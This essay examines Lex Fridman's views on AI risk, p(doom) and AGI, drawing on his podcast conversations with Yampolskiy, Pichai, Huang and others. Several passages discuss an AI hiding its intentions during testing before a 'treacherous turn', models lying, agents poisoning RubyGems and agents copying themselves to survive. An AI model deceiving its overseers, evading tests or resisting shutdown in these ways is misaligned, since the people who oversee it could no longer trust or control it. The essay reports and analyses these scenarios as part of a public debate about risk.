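# Lex Fridman's views on AI risk and artificial general intelligence

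## Who Lex Fridman is and how to tell his views from his questions

Lex Fridman (born 1983) is an American computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which he has interviewed many of the people who build advanced AI and some of those who most fear it. He is optimistic about AI and rejects the view that it is close to certain to destroy human civilization. In June 2024, he said that he expects a good future, in the introduction to the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, a conversation with an AI safety researcher who thinks destruction is close to certain. In June 2025, he told Google's chief executive that he puts the chance of destruction at about 10%, in the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*.

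Identifying Fridman's own views on AI takes some care because he mostly discusses it while interviewing other people, and interviewers say many things they don't believe.

### Career and podcast

Fridman studied computer science at Drexel University and finished a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering there in 2014. His dissertation was about recognising computer and phone users by their behaviour, such as typing rhythm and mouse movement. In 2015 he moved to MIT, where he worked at the AgeLab on how people behave in cars that do part of the driving.

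Many of Fridman's papers on driving use video of drivers' faces to work out where they are looking or how hard they are concentrating. One, on what six seconds of a driver's glances can predict, won a best-paper award in 2017 at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. His paper closest to AI safety is *Arguing Machines*, which proposes a way for people to supervise an opaque AI system that makes life-critical decisions. He demonstrated it on image classification and on AI-assisted steering in Tesla cars. None of the papers listed on his website is about general AI or how to control it. He speaks on those subjects as an engineer who isn't a specialist in them, though his views have some value because he has questioned many people who are.

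His best-known study, a 2019 preprint (a paper not yet peer-reviewed) on Tesla's Autopilot, reported that drivers stayed focused while the car did part of the work. Established research on people and automation suggested otherwise. Missy Cummings, a Duke University professor who advised the US road safety regulator, criticised the method and small sample and called the study "deeply flawed". The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar said he should have sought peer review before press coverage. The study later disappeared from MIT's website. Fridman left the AgeLab for an unpaid position elsewhere at MIT, and since 2022 he has been a research scientist at its Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

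Elon Musk liked the study, and Tesla flew Fridman in to interview him. In *The Idiot* (2025), a profile for the Columbia Journalism Review, Maddy Crowell traces Fridman's rise to that interview, which took his audience from the thousands into the millions. The study gave him his access to Silicon Valley. In it, he also made a public judgment about the safety of an AI system already on the road, using a method others could inspect. His judgment was reassuring but rested on thin evidence. That doesn't show he is wrong about far more powerful systems, but it is a reason to ask what data support any reassurance he offers about them.

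Fridman started the podcast in 2018 as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast and gave it his own name in 2020. *Lexicap*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's online collection of machine-made transcripts, lists the episodes in order, and the early ones are mostly about AI. The physicist Max Tegmark was the first guest and discussed his book on life with advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current systems, was fourth, the computer scientist Stuart Russell was ninth, on AI's long-term future, and Musk was eighteenth. Around episode 200, the guests included a smuggler for the Medellín cartel, a string theorist and an ultramarathon runner. Fridman has been talking with people who take the dangers of AI seriously since the show's first months, so unfamiliarity with their arguments doesn't explain his optimism.

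### The terms he uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, but people set the bar at different levels. Yampolskiy gave the older definition in 2024: a system that can perform in any domain where a human can, a sort of average artificial person. He thought existing systems had already passed that point when averaged over common human tasks. Fridman's definition, which he called loose when he gave it to Pichai in 2025, is expert human level in a lot of the main fields of human pursuit. It requires more skill than Yampolskiy's but less breadth, so the two men could agree on what a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

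Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Fridman described it to Pichai as what AGI turns into, "presumably quickly", by improving itself. That definition includes a forecast, since someone could accept the idea of superintelligence and still think the step from AGI would take decades.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future. Yampolskiy uses the term more narrowly to mean that everyone dies, and has separate names for futures of mass suffering and futures in which people live on but have lost their sense of purpose. The difference matters for reading Fridman because much of what he raised with Yampolskiy fits only the broader definition, with people alive and entertained but having no more say over their lives than zoo animals.

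The slang term p(doom) stands for a person's informal estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity or its civilization. Fridman has explained it in two ways. In the 2024 introduction it was the probability of AGI killing all humans; in 2025 it was the probability that AGI and then superintelligence destroy all of human civilization. Civilization could collapse and leave survivors, so the second event is broader than the first, and it is the second that his 10% refers to. He attached no period to the figure either. (When Yampolskiy asked what timeframe he had in mind for the same question, Fridman said a hundred years.)

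Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Yampolskiy objects that the maker, the owner and humanity want different things, so somebody must first decide whose intentions count.

### What counts as his own statement

A claim can safely be attributed to Fridman when he makes it in his own voice, whether in his introduction to an episode, in a first-person remark during the conversation, or as a guest on someone else's show. His questions, and arguments he makes on behalf of someone who isn't present, can't safely be treated as his views. The Yampolskiy episode contains nearly all of these forms, sometimes within a minute of each other.

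Fridman's own views are easy to identify in its introduction, where he has no guest to please or provoke. He tells listeners that he is excited about the future and believes "it will be a good one", and that people must not ignore the risks, including existential ones. The introduction also includes a range of 1% to 20% for p(doom), but that is what engineers at the leading AI companies tend to tell him, and he gives no figure of his own.

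Fridman's first-person remarks need closer reading, because he often moves from his own view to somebody else's without a pause. About 53 minutes in, he says he has a "fundamental belief" that humans faced with danger can come up with ways to defend against it, which is as plain a statement of his own view as he makes anywhere. A minute or so later, in the same speech, he describes a policy of continuing to build AI in the open until the dangers become visible, then letting regulators and engineers respond. He presents this as an intuition that other people hold and closes with "That's kind of the notion." This passage alone shows only that he described the policy sympathetically, not that he holds that view himself.

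Fridman's questions often suggest his own views. Earlier in the conversation, he asked whether Yampolskiy didn't think it possible to anticipate the ways an AI might do harm and defend against them, as people do in computer security. The question suggests that Fridman thinks it is possible, but that is weak evidence on its own, because a good interviewer would ask Yampolskiy this whatever he believed himself. The "fundamental belief" he stated half an hour later shows that he meant it. He also asked why AI systems couldn't build each person a private video-game universe to get lost in, but no similar statement backs up that question, so it shouldn't be counted among his hopes.

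The clearest example of Fridman arguing for someone else's view is his defense of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun holds that people design AI and therefore control its risks, and that open research is the best way to understand those risks. Fridman asked Yampolskiy to argue that LeCun is right and then that he is wrong. Yampolskiy said he couldn't do the first, so Fridman did it himself over the next several minutes. He argued that current systems are nothing like nuclear weapons, that capability grows gradually, and that openness lets many people study failures while they still do little harm. Fridman may well agree with some of this, but he made the argument because Yampolskiy had not.

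About an hour in, he told Yampolskiy that "a lot of" his own disagreements were just playing devil's advocate, to challenge the ideas and explore them together. He didn't say which ones, so some of his first-person remarks in the conversation may not be his own views. About ten minutes earlier, he had said he saw no evidence that AI companies were building systems able to make their own decisions with no human involved, and he attributed much of their talk of superintelligence to marketing. He probably believed this, since he returned to the point and gave technical reasons. Remarks like this deserve real weight only when he repeats them to a different guest or in a setting where he isn't testing an opponent.

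Fridman answers questions about his own views when he is a guest on other people's shows. In 2021, on the Huberman Lab episode *Dr. Lex Fridman*, he talked with the host, neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, about friendship between humans and robots and his own dream of machines that guide people to be the best versions of themselves.

In his introduction to the 2021 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Saagar Enjeti*, Fridman told listeners that when he says something it is because he is "genuinely thinking and struggling with the ideas", that he has no agenda, and that he is constantly evolving. If that is right, his statements are honest but provisional, and a remark from 2021 is poor evidence of what he thought in 2025.

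### What his agreement with a guest is worth

Critics are less generous about how he works. In 2023 Julia Black of Business Insider described the podcast as a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite", and Elizabeth Lopatto wrote in The Verge that he is a "softball interviewer" with a following among this elite. Helen Lewis argued in The Atlantic in 2024 that he doesn't even pretend to be detached, noting that he interviews friends, including Ivanka Trump and Jared Kushner. Crowell's profile for CJR gives examples of him nodding along or staying silent while political leaders made contestable claims. Fridman has responded to this sort of complaint by saying that he is not a journalist.

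Fridman's defenders see his interviewing manner as a strength. Manolis Kellis, an MIT professor, told the Boston Globe in 2024 that Fridman listens to learn and isn't pushing an agenda. The MIT physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek credited him with helping people understand science, at a higher intellectual level than many journalists. Bhaskar Sunkara, president of The Nation, told Crowell that letting people talk at length on their own terms reveals a lot about their worldviews. All three have been guests on the show, and Karpathy lists Kellis as a guest on four of the first 142 episodes. The critics have a stake too, since Fridman competes with reporters for interviews.

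Whichever side of this argument is right, a "yes" from Fridman in the middle of an interview is weak evidence of his own view, and his silence is even weaker evidence. If the critics are right, he agrees with powerful guests partly to keep them comfortable. If Kellis is right, he agrees because he is following the guest's line of thought to see where it goes.

Fridman is softer with some guests than others, though. He contested Yampolskiy's case for more than an hour but was gentler with Pichai. When Pichai argued that humanity would unite to reduce the danger from AI if it were really high, Fridman replied that this was "really, really, well put". He didn't raise the objection that Yampolskiy had pressed on him a year earlier, that with superintelligence there may be no second chance. He may have agreed with Pichai, and he may also have liked him. He mentioned in the same episode of the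 Lex Fridman Podcast that the two had taken a walk together the year before, and he praised Google's products at length.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman told a guest that he had faith in people's ability to meet danger. The guest thought this faith was mistaken, and agreeing would have been easier, so Fridman's later agreement with Pichai is probably sincere. He then added that anyone estimating the chance of doom with AI should also estimate the chance of doom without it. This point needs no support from another episode, because Fridman raised it himself and said he believed it.

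## How likely he thinks catastrophe is, and why he rejects near-certain doom

Fridman talked publicly about existential risk for years before he estimated its probability, and some of his earlier remarks were more alarmed than one would expect from the 10% estimate he gave Pichai in 2025.

### His statements in order

In early 2021, Fridman opened physicist Max Tegmark's second appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast with a complaint about AI researchers. He said most of them don't think deeply about existential risk, because current algorithms seem useful but dumb and it is hard to imagine them wrecking civilization. He understood this attitude but found it "very troublesome". It reminded him of a lobster sitting in lukewarm water that was cold a minute ago, and he said he felt a kinship with the lobster. He thought the future of civilization might well be at stake, and that the algorithms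 behind social media already had far more intelligence and power than any one person. He was speaking for himself, before Tegmark came on, so this is good evidence that he thought the risk was real and that his own field was neglecting it, though he didn't say how large the risk was.

In March 2023, Fridman talked for more than three hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people first learn how to align it. They spent 52 minutes on how AGI might do this, according to the outline of *Lex Fridman Podcast* #368. To show what a gap in intelligence means, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a fast-thinking human shut in a box in a world of much slower aliens. Fridman was more interested in whether a system trained on human writing would be deeply human in some way. Yudkowsky answered that a machine can learn to predict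 what people write without becoming like them. If Fridman's suspicion is right, a superintelligence is less likely to be indifferent to people, which would make catastrophe much less likely. But he raised it as a question, and he didn't use it against Yampolskiy the following year.

When Fridman introduced Yampolskiy on his podcast in June 2024, he contrasted the estimates of 1% to 20% he hears from engineers with Yampolskiy's 99.99%, "and many more nines". Engineers are a biased sample, because someone who thinks the work will probably kill everyone is less likely to take the job or stay in it. Yampolskiy told Fridman that the people in charge of safety at AI companies had been leaving.

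Fridman came closest to giving his own figure about 100 minutes into that conversation. He had argued that it isn't trivial to turn a very capable tool into an agent, a system that makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal. Yampolskiy said that he might be right, but that even a 10% chance of being wrong would mean betting all of humanity on it. Fridman agreed that the chance was "definitely not like 1 or 0%" and moved on to current language models. He was estimating his chance of being wrong about agents rather than the chance of doom, but he plainly didn't regard the danger as negligible.

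A year later, in his podcast episode with Pichai, he brought up p(doom), called it a "ridiculous concept", then said "my p(doom) is about 10%". He didn't explain how he arrived at that figure. It falls in the middle of the range that engineers had given him, so he may have absorbed the view of the people he talks to. This is the latest figure found as of December 2026, but he may have given a newer one on X or in a later episode.

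No comment from Fridman has turned up on the public dispute over p(doom) in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the dispute began when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The number shocked many people who had never heard of p(doom), although prominent figures had given similar estimates for years. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, has estimated 10% to 20%.

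Fridman's 10% is a much milder claim than Hubinger's, because it is the chance of civilization falling at any time rather than of everyone dying within ten years. If Fridman had in mind the hundred years he once suggested to Yampolskiy, and the risk is the same every year, his figure works out to about 1% per decade.

Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such figures and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. This applies to Fridman's number too, since there are no past superintelligences to count. But people can have rough degrees of belief about events that have never happened, and Axios notes that inside an AI company "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Fridman's number is probably best read the same way. He expects things to go well but thinks there is a serious chance he's wrong.

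### The argument with Yampolskiy

Yampolskiy's case rests on the claim that people can't control a superintelligence indefinitely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he compared a permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to make the most complex software ever with no bugs on the first try, and it would have to stay free of bugs for a century or more while it learned, modified itself and dealt with malicious people. In his view, a failure could destroy humanity, which can't be replaced the way a bank replaces a hacked credit card.

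Fridman first questioned the leap from a chatbot doing something its developers didn't intend to an AI killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage a system does is proportionate to its capabilities, so a failure that is harmless today would be catastrophic in a system able to affect everyone. Fridman then suggested that there are only so many ways to commit mass murder, and that people could think them through and prepare. Yampolskiy answered that squirrels planning to kill humans would also have a list of methods, and that the list wouldn't include any that humans could come up with. This is a good reply to the idea that defenders can foresee every attack, but it is weaker against defenses that don't depend on guessing the method, such as limits on what a system can reach.

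Fridman and Yampolskiy spent longer on how quickly AI could become dangerous. Fridman couldn't see how it would jump from helping people write emails to destroying civilization. He expected people to learn from each model what kinds of danger the next might bring, and to build defenses in advance. Yampolskiy asked him to imagine a nine-month training run in which the system becomes superintelligent after two months, but its developers don't test it until the end, when it is already dangerous. Even a system that passes its tests, he said, might go on learning after release, as a child does. Yampolskiy said he would accept Fridman's argument if developers could list exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it, but that they can't.

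That test is stricter than necessary for Fridman's argument, since he claimed only that people could anticipate the kinds of risk. But his 2021 lobster analogy weakens that argument, because the lobster stays in the pot as the water gradually warms. Gradual progress gives people more time to react, but it also gives them time to get used to each step. Fridman used the image again in 2024 for a different concern. He said he was really concerned about the "slow boiling" of people handing more and more of their lives and thinking over to automation, and he described his personal worries as mostly near-term and non-existential.

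Fridman accepted that a model might have abilities nobody had tested, such as writing Chinese poetry or computer viruses, but he was "really struggling with" the idea that its hidden abilities could be orders of magnitude more dangerous than its known ones. Yampolskiy said that you could talk to a savant without realizing that he can multiply 20-digit numbers in his head, because you have to know to ask. The example shows that abilities can stay hidden, but it doesn't show that a system that looks easy to control could in fact be impossible to control.

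Yampolskiy's better answer was the "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a system that behaves well until it has a reason to change. Such a system might know it is being tested and wait ten years while it gathers resources and makes backups. Fridman objected that people would first have to give it access to things like the power supply and the economy, and that this trust takes one or two decades to build. Yampolskiy said people would demand that AI be put in charge once it got better results, and Fridman answered "Absolutely". That was a real concession, because it means an AI's good behavior could give it the power to do harm.

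He also doubted that current machine learning could produce such a system, and said there had been no examples of AI systems doing a lot of damage. These points have aged badly. In *P(doom)*, from September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed to a growing list of cyberattacks by AI agents, including OpenAI's, and said agents had also poisoned RubyGems, a public store of code that many programmers rely on. He added that people can still turn these agents off once they find them, and he thought it was possible, but not close, that agents would break into data centers to copy themselves and survive. Yampolskiy's uncontrollable system hasn't arrived, but Fridman could no longer say that nobody knows what the danger looks like.

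When Fridman suggested that a shortage of computing power could delay all this by decades, Yampolskiy was happy to accept it. Fridman thought decades would make tools for AI safety much more realistic, but Yampolskiy didn't think time or money would help enough. Ten times the computing power gives a better model, he said, but ten times the funding doesn't give a safety organization ten times the results, so the gap between AI capabilities and safety keeps widening. Fridman said it still felt like an engineering problem to him, and that humanity has repeatedly got into trouble and found a way out. That record is biased evidence, because a species that had failed to find a way out even once wouldn't be around to look back.

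The two men never worked out how to get from "perfect safety is impossible" to "doom is nearly certain". A 99.99% chance of destruction within a hundred years requires a risk of about 9% every year, while a 10% chance requires only about 0.1% a year. Yampolskiy's point that there is always a bug is compatible with either. The risk depends on how often a bug would be fatal and whether fatal bugs become rarer over time.

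Long time horizons are also a problem for Fridman's estimate, because any constant yearly risk, however small, eventually adds up to near-certainty. His 10% has no time limit, so if he means it literally, he must expect the risk to fall over time. For example, a risk of 5% in the first decade that halved every decade after that would add up to just under 10%. For the risk to fall like this, people would have to get better at controlling AI faster than AI gets harder to control. Yampolskiy gave reasons to expect the opposite, and Fridman mostly responded by expressing faith in people.

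### Whether people would unite in time

Pichai argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the risk is "self-modulating" because people will unite against the danger once it is high. Fridman agreed that people come together "as the threat becomes more concrete and real".

This only works if the threat becomes concrete while people can still act, and a treacherous turn would give them no such warning. Fridman had an answer in 2024, although he didn't repeat it to Pichai. He expected early AI systems to be mediocre liars, so people would catch them, notice that they were improving, and start working seriously on how to stop it. Yampolskiy said he was less worried about models that lie now than about a model that changes its mind after people have come to depend on it, as someone from a religious family might read new books and lose their faith. Methods for catching models that lie now would help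 with that only if they also worked on a system that hadn't yet turned.

Even if there is a warning, people may not act on it. Yampolskiy compares small AI accidents to vaccines. He argues that if an accident kills 12 people, everyone sees that life goes on and that smoking kills far more, and the research continues. Fridman replied that it matters how people die, and that people would react very differently to an AI murdering someone than to a rise in accidents caused by automation. He is probably right, but his argument then depends on a warning that is dramatic enough to frighten governments and small enough to survive.

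The events of September 2026 are a partial test. No catastrophe had occurred, only a resignation post and a percentage. Yet within days, Ronacher recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace the development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said they wanted this too. Such quick agreement among three fierce competitors is some evidence for Fridman's view. But they had only stated an intention, and Hubinger had just said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Ronacher shared Amodei's observations and many of his concerns but felt "in strong opposition" to the essay. People can agree that a threat is real and still disagree about what to do, while Pichai's argument depends on them agreeing on both.

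Pichai said the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" and that he is optimistic because he expects people to respond to it. This argument can also undermine itself, because if everyone became optimistic for the same reason, nobody would feel any urgency to respond.

### Doom with AI and without it

In the Pichai episode, Fridman also compared the risk of doom with AI to the risk without it. He said that humans have plenty of other ways to destroy themselves, and that AI could make this less likely by making people smarter and kinder and by easing the resource shortages that often lead to war. He said AI might even save civilization "from all the other threats".

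The comparison is a fair one to ask for, but Fridman gave only one of the numbers it needs. The others here are invented for illustration. Let b be the risk to civilization without AI, and let r be the share of that risk that AI would remove. Suppose that AI also brings a separate, independent 10% risk of its own. Civilization then has to survive both AI and whatever is left of the other dangers:

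total risk = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − b(1 − r))

If b is 20% and AI removes 75% of it, the other dangers shrink to 5% and the total comes to 14.5%. That is better than 20%, so in this case Fridman is right and building AI makes civilization safer. The result changes a lot with b:

| Risk without AI (b) | Total risk if AI removes 75% of b | Share of b that AI must remove to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.1% | Impossible |
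| 10% | 12.3% | 100% |
| 20% | 14.5% | 44% |
| 50% | 21.3% | 11% |

If the risk of catastrophe without AI is below 10%, AI can't lower the total risk, because it adds more than it could remove. Fridman's argument therefore works only if civilization is in considerable danger without AI. That is hard to reconcile with his belief that humans find ways to defend themselves against danger. If they are that good at it, the risk without AI is small and there isn't much for AI to save them from. If they aren't, he has less reason to trust them to deal with AI.

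AI could also make the other dangers worse. One fear Axios lists is that AI will make it much easier to design biological weapons or cripple critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether Fridman's 10% includes people destroying civilization with AI's help. If it doesn't, r could be negative. If b is 20% and AI increases the other dangers by half, the total would be 37%.

The comparison also leaves out the options between building superintelligence and having no AI. Slower development would leave people exposed to the other dangers for longer but give safety research more time. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy proposed building narrow systems for particular problems, as researchers did for predicting protein shapes, and he thought these could provide most of the benefits. If such systems removed only half of the other risk but had just a 1% risk of their own, the total with b at 20%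 would be 10.9%, lower than the 14.5% for the more powerful kind.

Fridman responded in 2024 that companies probably only wanted to build narrow AI. He thought that by AGI they meant narrow AI "with amazing capabilities", and that they wouldn't want a system they couldn't control because they couldn't make money from it. If he was right, the industry was already taking the safer route. But the 10% estimate he gave Pichai a year later was for superintelligence, which is very different from narrow AI.

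## What he expects of AGI, and the place of love in his optimism

Along with his trust in people, Fridman has an unusual hope that they could grow close to machines and become kinder as a result. He explained this at length on Huberman Lab in 2021. He would like every home to have a robot that is a companion rather than a dishwasher, something like a dog that also speaks your language and understands why you are excited or hurt. He believes that most people have a loneliness they haven't explored, and that talking with machines would help them explore it and become "better people towards each other", so he wasn't proposing robots as a substitute for friends.

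### The companion he wanted to build

Fridman thought the missing piece was memory. The AI systems of 2021 could recognise people and microphones in a room, but a week later they couldn't remember having talked with those people. Researchers call this problem lifelong learning, and he hoped to work on it. He said, for example, that if your refrigerator remembered the nights you were heartbroken and eating ice cream, you would become very attached to it. He thought a machine could help with loneliness without a body, as long as it had a voice and could listen.

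He thought the robot should be able to say no, have goals of its own and even leave, rather than be a servant. He also wanted users to be able to leave, by deleting all their data instantly, and he thought that people with this freedom would stay.

He wanted to use the same kind of companion to fix social media. It would belong to the user, learn which posts and people made them feel worse, and guide them toward long-term happiness instead of keeping them scrolling. He was thinking of building a startup around the idea, though he said on Huberman Lab that his colleagues doubted it could be done and that perhaps it was too early.

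It is hard to say what such a companion should aim for. Fridman had explained earlier in the conversation that a learning system needs an objective function, an equation that defines what counts as good. Personal growth is harder to put in an equation than minutes spent watching. Fridman would leave the judgment to the user, because he didn't want any central authority deciding what people see. He said that if someone believes the earth is flat, is happy and is a good parent, the companion should show them as much flat-earth material as possible, with opposing views if they say they like a challenge. But a system that measures growth by how people feel about themselves could score well by flattering them instead of acting like a friend who can say no.

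### What chatbots have done for loneliness

Chatbots gained some of the memory Fridman wanted in an AI companion before anyone had solved lifelong learning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, from the end of January, the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert said that ChatGPT carries details from one chat to another and will mention his dog's name. He expected chatbots to start asking people how they felt after a doctor's appointment, and he thought humans were very susceptible to this. The other guest, Sebastian Raschka, explained that the memory mostly works by putting old information back into the text the model reads. That lets the model follow a user's preferences but doesn't give it new abilities.

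*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Cathy Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a four-week randomized trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Each participant used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations, the closest to what Fridman had in mind, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but somewhat less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialized less with other people.

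That last result is the worrying one for Fridman's hope, since he expected time with a machine to improve people's relationships with each other. It is also the weakest result, because participants chose how much to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better than having none, and four weeks is short compared with the years of shared moments he described. The trial doesn't refute his hope, but it gives no sign that the effect he predicted happens by itself with an ordinary chatbot.

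He would probably reply that companies haven't built the right companion. In 2021 he argued that serving users' long-term happiness could make more money than maximizing engagement. When Lambert told him in 2026 that ads would eventually pay for chatbots, he said "Oh my goodness" and said he hoped companies would mark the ads clearly. A company that earns money from users' attention to its chatbot has the same incentive to maximize engagement as the social networks he wanted to replace.

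Fridman has also become more cautious about robots in the home. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that robotics won't be solved on the timescale companies promise. He thought his field hardly talked about safety, although a robot living with people can almost never be allowed to fail. Two months later, in the podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he praised AI in a more modest role than that of a family member. He told Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, that a chatbot is "a great life coach" for practical questions, such as which skills to learn when you are worried about your job, but said he didn't mean "therapy problems". In 2021, he had used a great therapist as one of his models for what a machine could be.

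### Three claims about love

When Fridman talks about love and AI, he may mean that people can love machines, that machines might deserve love or return it, or that human goodness makes a good outcome likely. These claims need different evidence, and a person could accept any one and reject the others.

Some of Fridman's best evidence that people can love machines comes from his own experience. He said on the Huberman Lab podcast that he had programmed several Roomba vacuum cleaners to scream and moan when someone kicked them, and that they felt human to him "almost immediately". He also found it hard to kick a legged robot, although it recovers perfectly well, and said he had to start seeing it as an object, as he imagines a surgeon must do with a patient. Most roboticists try to avoid treating machines as if they were alive, but Fridman calls the tendency to do so a superpower and wants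 engineers to use it. A sound effect was enough to make the Roombas seem human to him, and it would work just as well for a company that wanted to sell something.

He has been less consistent about whether a machine could deserve love. In 2021 he said a robot is a being, if currently a dumb one, and that robots will one day have rights. His reason was that people can't have a deep relationship with a robot unless they treat it as something that deserves respect. That argument is based on what people need, so it would apply even if the robot felt nothing. In the same conversation he said current systems get no pleasure from discovering things.

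In March 2026, Fridman and Huang discussed whether machines could feel. Huang said he didn't think his chips would ever feel nervous. Fridman replied that it was very hard to imagine a computer falling in love or fearing death, but that he was open to surprise because the results of making AI systems larger had surprised him a lot in recent months and years. A few minutes later, he called AI an "incredible tool" that makes humans more powerful. He may have been following Huang, who had just said that intelligence is a commodity, but the description contrasts sharply with his earlier complaint that roboticists see their robots as servants.

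Human goodness is the only one of the three that directly bears on catastrophe, and Fridman partly argues for it. He told Pichai that AI could make people kinder and so less likely to destroy themselves. The companions he described in 2021 would be one way to do this, since people who understand their own loneliness might be less cruel to others. Researchers can test one step of this argument, and the chatbot trial doesn't support that step.

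The rest of his optimism is closer to faith. At the end of the January episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman said that humans would win a war like the one in the Terminator films. "It's hard to explain how we figure it out, but we do," he said, and he apologized for the ridiculousness. He was half joking, but he had expressed the same confidence to Yampolskiy. It was confidence that people are clever, which is different from believing that they are good. In the March episode, Fridman asked Huang what gave him hope, and it was Huang who said that he trusts people's kindness and generosity.

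Goodness helps with some dangers more than others. It makes people less likely to use AI as a weapon and more likely to cooperate when something goes wrong. But Fridman said in January that even "relatively dumb AI applied at scale" could destabilize civilization, and that may take only a few people, however decent everyone else is. Kind engineers can also build a system they don't know how to control. Love could even make control harder. Fridman's ideal companion has its own goals and can refuse its owner, and people who love such a machine may be slow to switch it off. Fridman himself struggles to kick a robot that can't feel it.

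In 2021, Fridman gave a more careful reason for optimism that didn't involve love. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, kept improving, and David Silver, who led the work, had told him that the team hadn't found its limit. Fridman said on the Huberman Lab podcast that a process like this could be terrifying in an area that matters more to society than chess. He found it exciting "if you supervise it correctly" and make sure that its goals match people's. This reasoning makes a good outcome depend on solving the alignment problem, and it fits his later 10% estimate better than the idea that humans always win does.

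### What he says AGI is, and when

Fridman has used at least three criteria for AGI since mid-2025. The one he gave Pichai that June, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, was about expertise. Earlier in that conversation, he had called it an open question whether AI would reach the point of improving itself. This seems to conflict with his remark that AGI would presumably turn into superintelligence quickly. He may have meant that he isn't sure AI will get that far, but that progress would be fast if it did.

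He also compared AI to the invention of farming. People settled to grow food, and this led to pottery, trade and government, none of which a nomad could have predicted. If AI is like that, nobody should be very confident about its long-run effects, including Fridman in his hopes and Yampolskiy in his fears.

In January 2026, Fridman told Lambert and Raschka on his podcast that he wasn't sure about a popular test for AGI, whether an AI could replace a remote worker. He preferred the milestones in AI 2027, a report that describes how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. The first is a superhuman coder, which can do all the programming that AI research needs. People would use it to build an AI that does the research itself, that AI would become superintelligent at research, and full superintelligence would follow. By Fridman's account, AI 2027 first predicted this for 2027 or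 2028, and the average forecast later moved to 2031. "My prediction is probably even beyond 2031," he said. He didn't say which milestone he meant, but it was probably the superhuman coder, because he went straight on to how difficult it is to fully automate programming.

His doubts were about big, messy software. Lambert expected AI to be adding features to a program like Slack within the year. Fridman doubted it, saying that even moving the tabs in the Chrome browser from the top to the side was "not a next year thing". He also thought websites were a poor test, because a badly written site will usually still load, and he wanted to see AI write software to manage a fleet of cars. Lambert answered that in one of Anthropic's tests its model Claude had almost rebuilt Slack from scratch. A couple of minutes later, and only about ten minutes after giving his date, Fridman said he was becoming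 "more and more bullish in general" and that some programmers' doubts came from not knowing how to use the tools. Coding agents have improved a great deal since January, so he may no longer hold to that date.

In February he interviewed Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can download and run themselves. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *OpenClaw* episode page calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where programmers share code. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, describes it as a kind of digital employee that works on its own, and reports that Steinberger built it in an hour. This is some evidence against Fridman's 2024 remark to Yampolskiy that turning a capable tool into an agent isn't trivial. OpenClaw is nothing like the uncontrollable superintelligence that Yampolskiy fears, and it relies on models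 that other people spent years developing, but once those models were good enough, one programmer could turn them into an agent very quickly.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March, Fridman used a third yardstick for AGI, which was whether an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He called this a "ridiculous definition." He asked Huang how long it would take using something like OpenClaw, and suggested 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He pointed out that Fridman hadn't said the company must last. An agent might make a little app that a few billion people each pay 50 cents to use, and the company could go out of business soon after. Huang then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero.

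Huang's answer shows a weakness in the definition, because an AI could meet it by luck. If each of 100,000 agents has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a hit app, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, although each one is almost certain to fail. A better test would measure how often an agent succeeds. Fridman sounded surprised and asked whether Huang really thought an AI could run a company like that, but didn't say he agreed. The exchange is therefore poor evidence that Fridman thinks AGI is already here.

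His definitions of AGI have moved from what an AI knows to what it can get done. In January he said the real question was when AI would cause an obvious jump in economic output, which he hadn't yet seen. Such a jump is easier to check than expertise across many fields, but an AI could be dangerous before it affects the economic statistics, and it could make many people richer without being close to AGI.

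### What AI is for, and what happens to work

The benefit that seems to excite Fridman most may not need AGI at all. In 2025 he told Pichai on the Lex Fridman Podcast that AI "unlocks the cognitive capabilities of the entire 8 billion". In January 2026 he said that chatbots make human knowledge accessible to the whole world, and that this was gigantic and people were taking it for granted. He imagined children everywhere learning whatever they want. He thought this was probably where the real economic growth would come from, gradually rather than in a sudden leap, and said it was how people would get to Mars.

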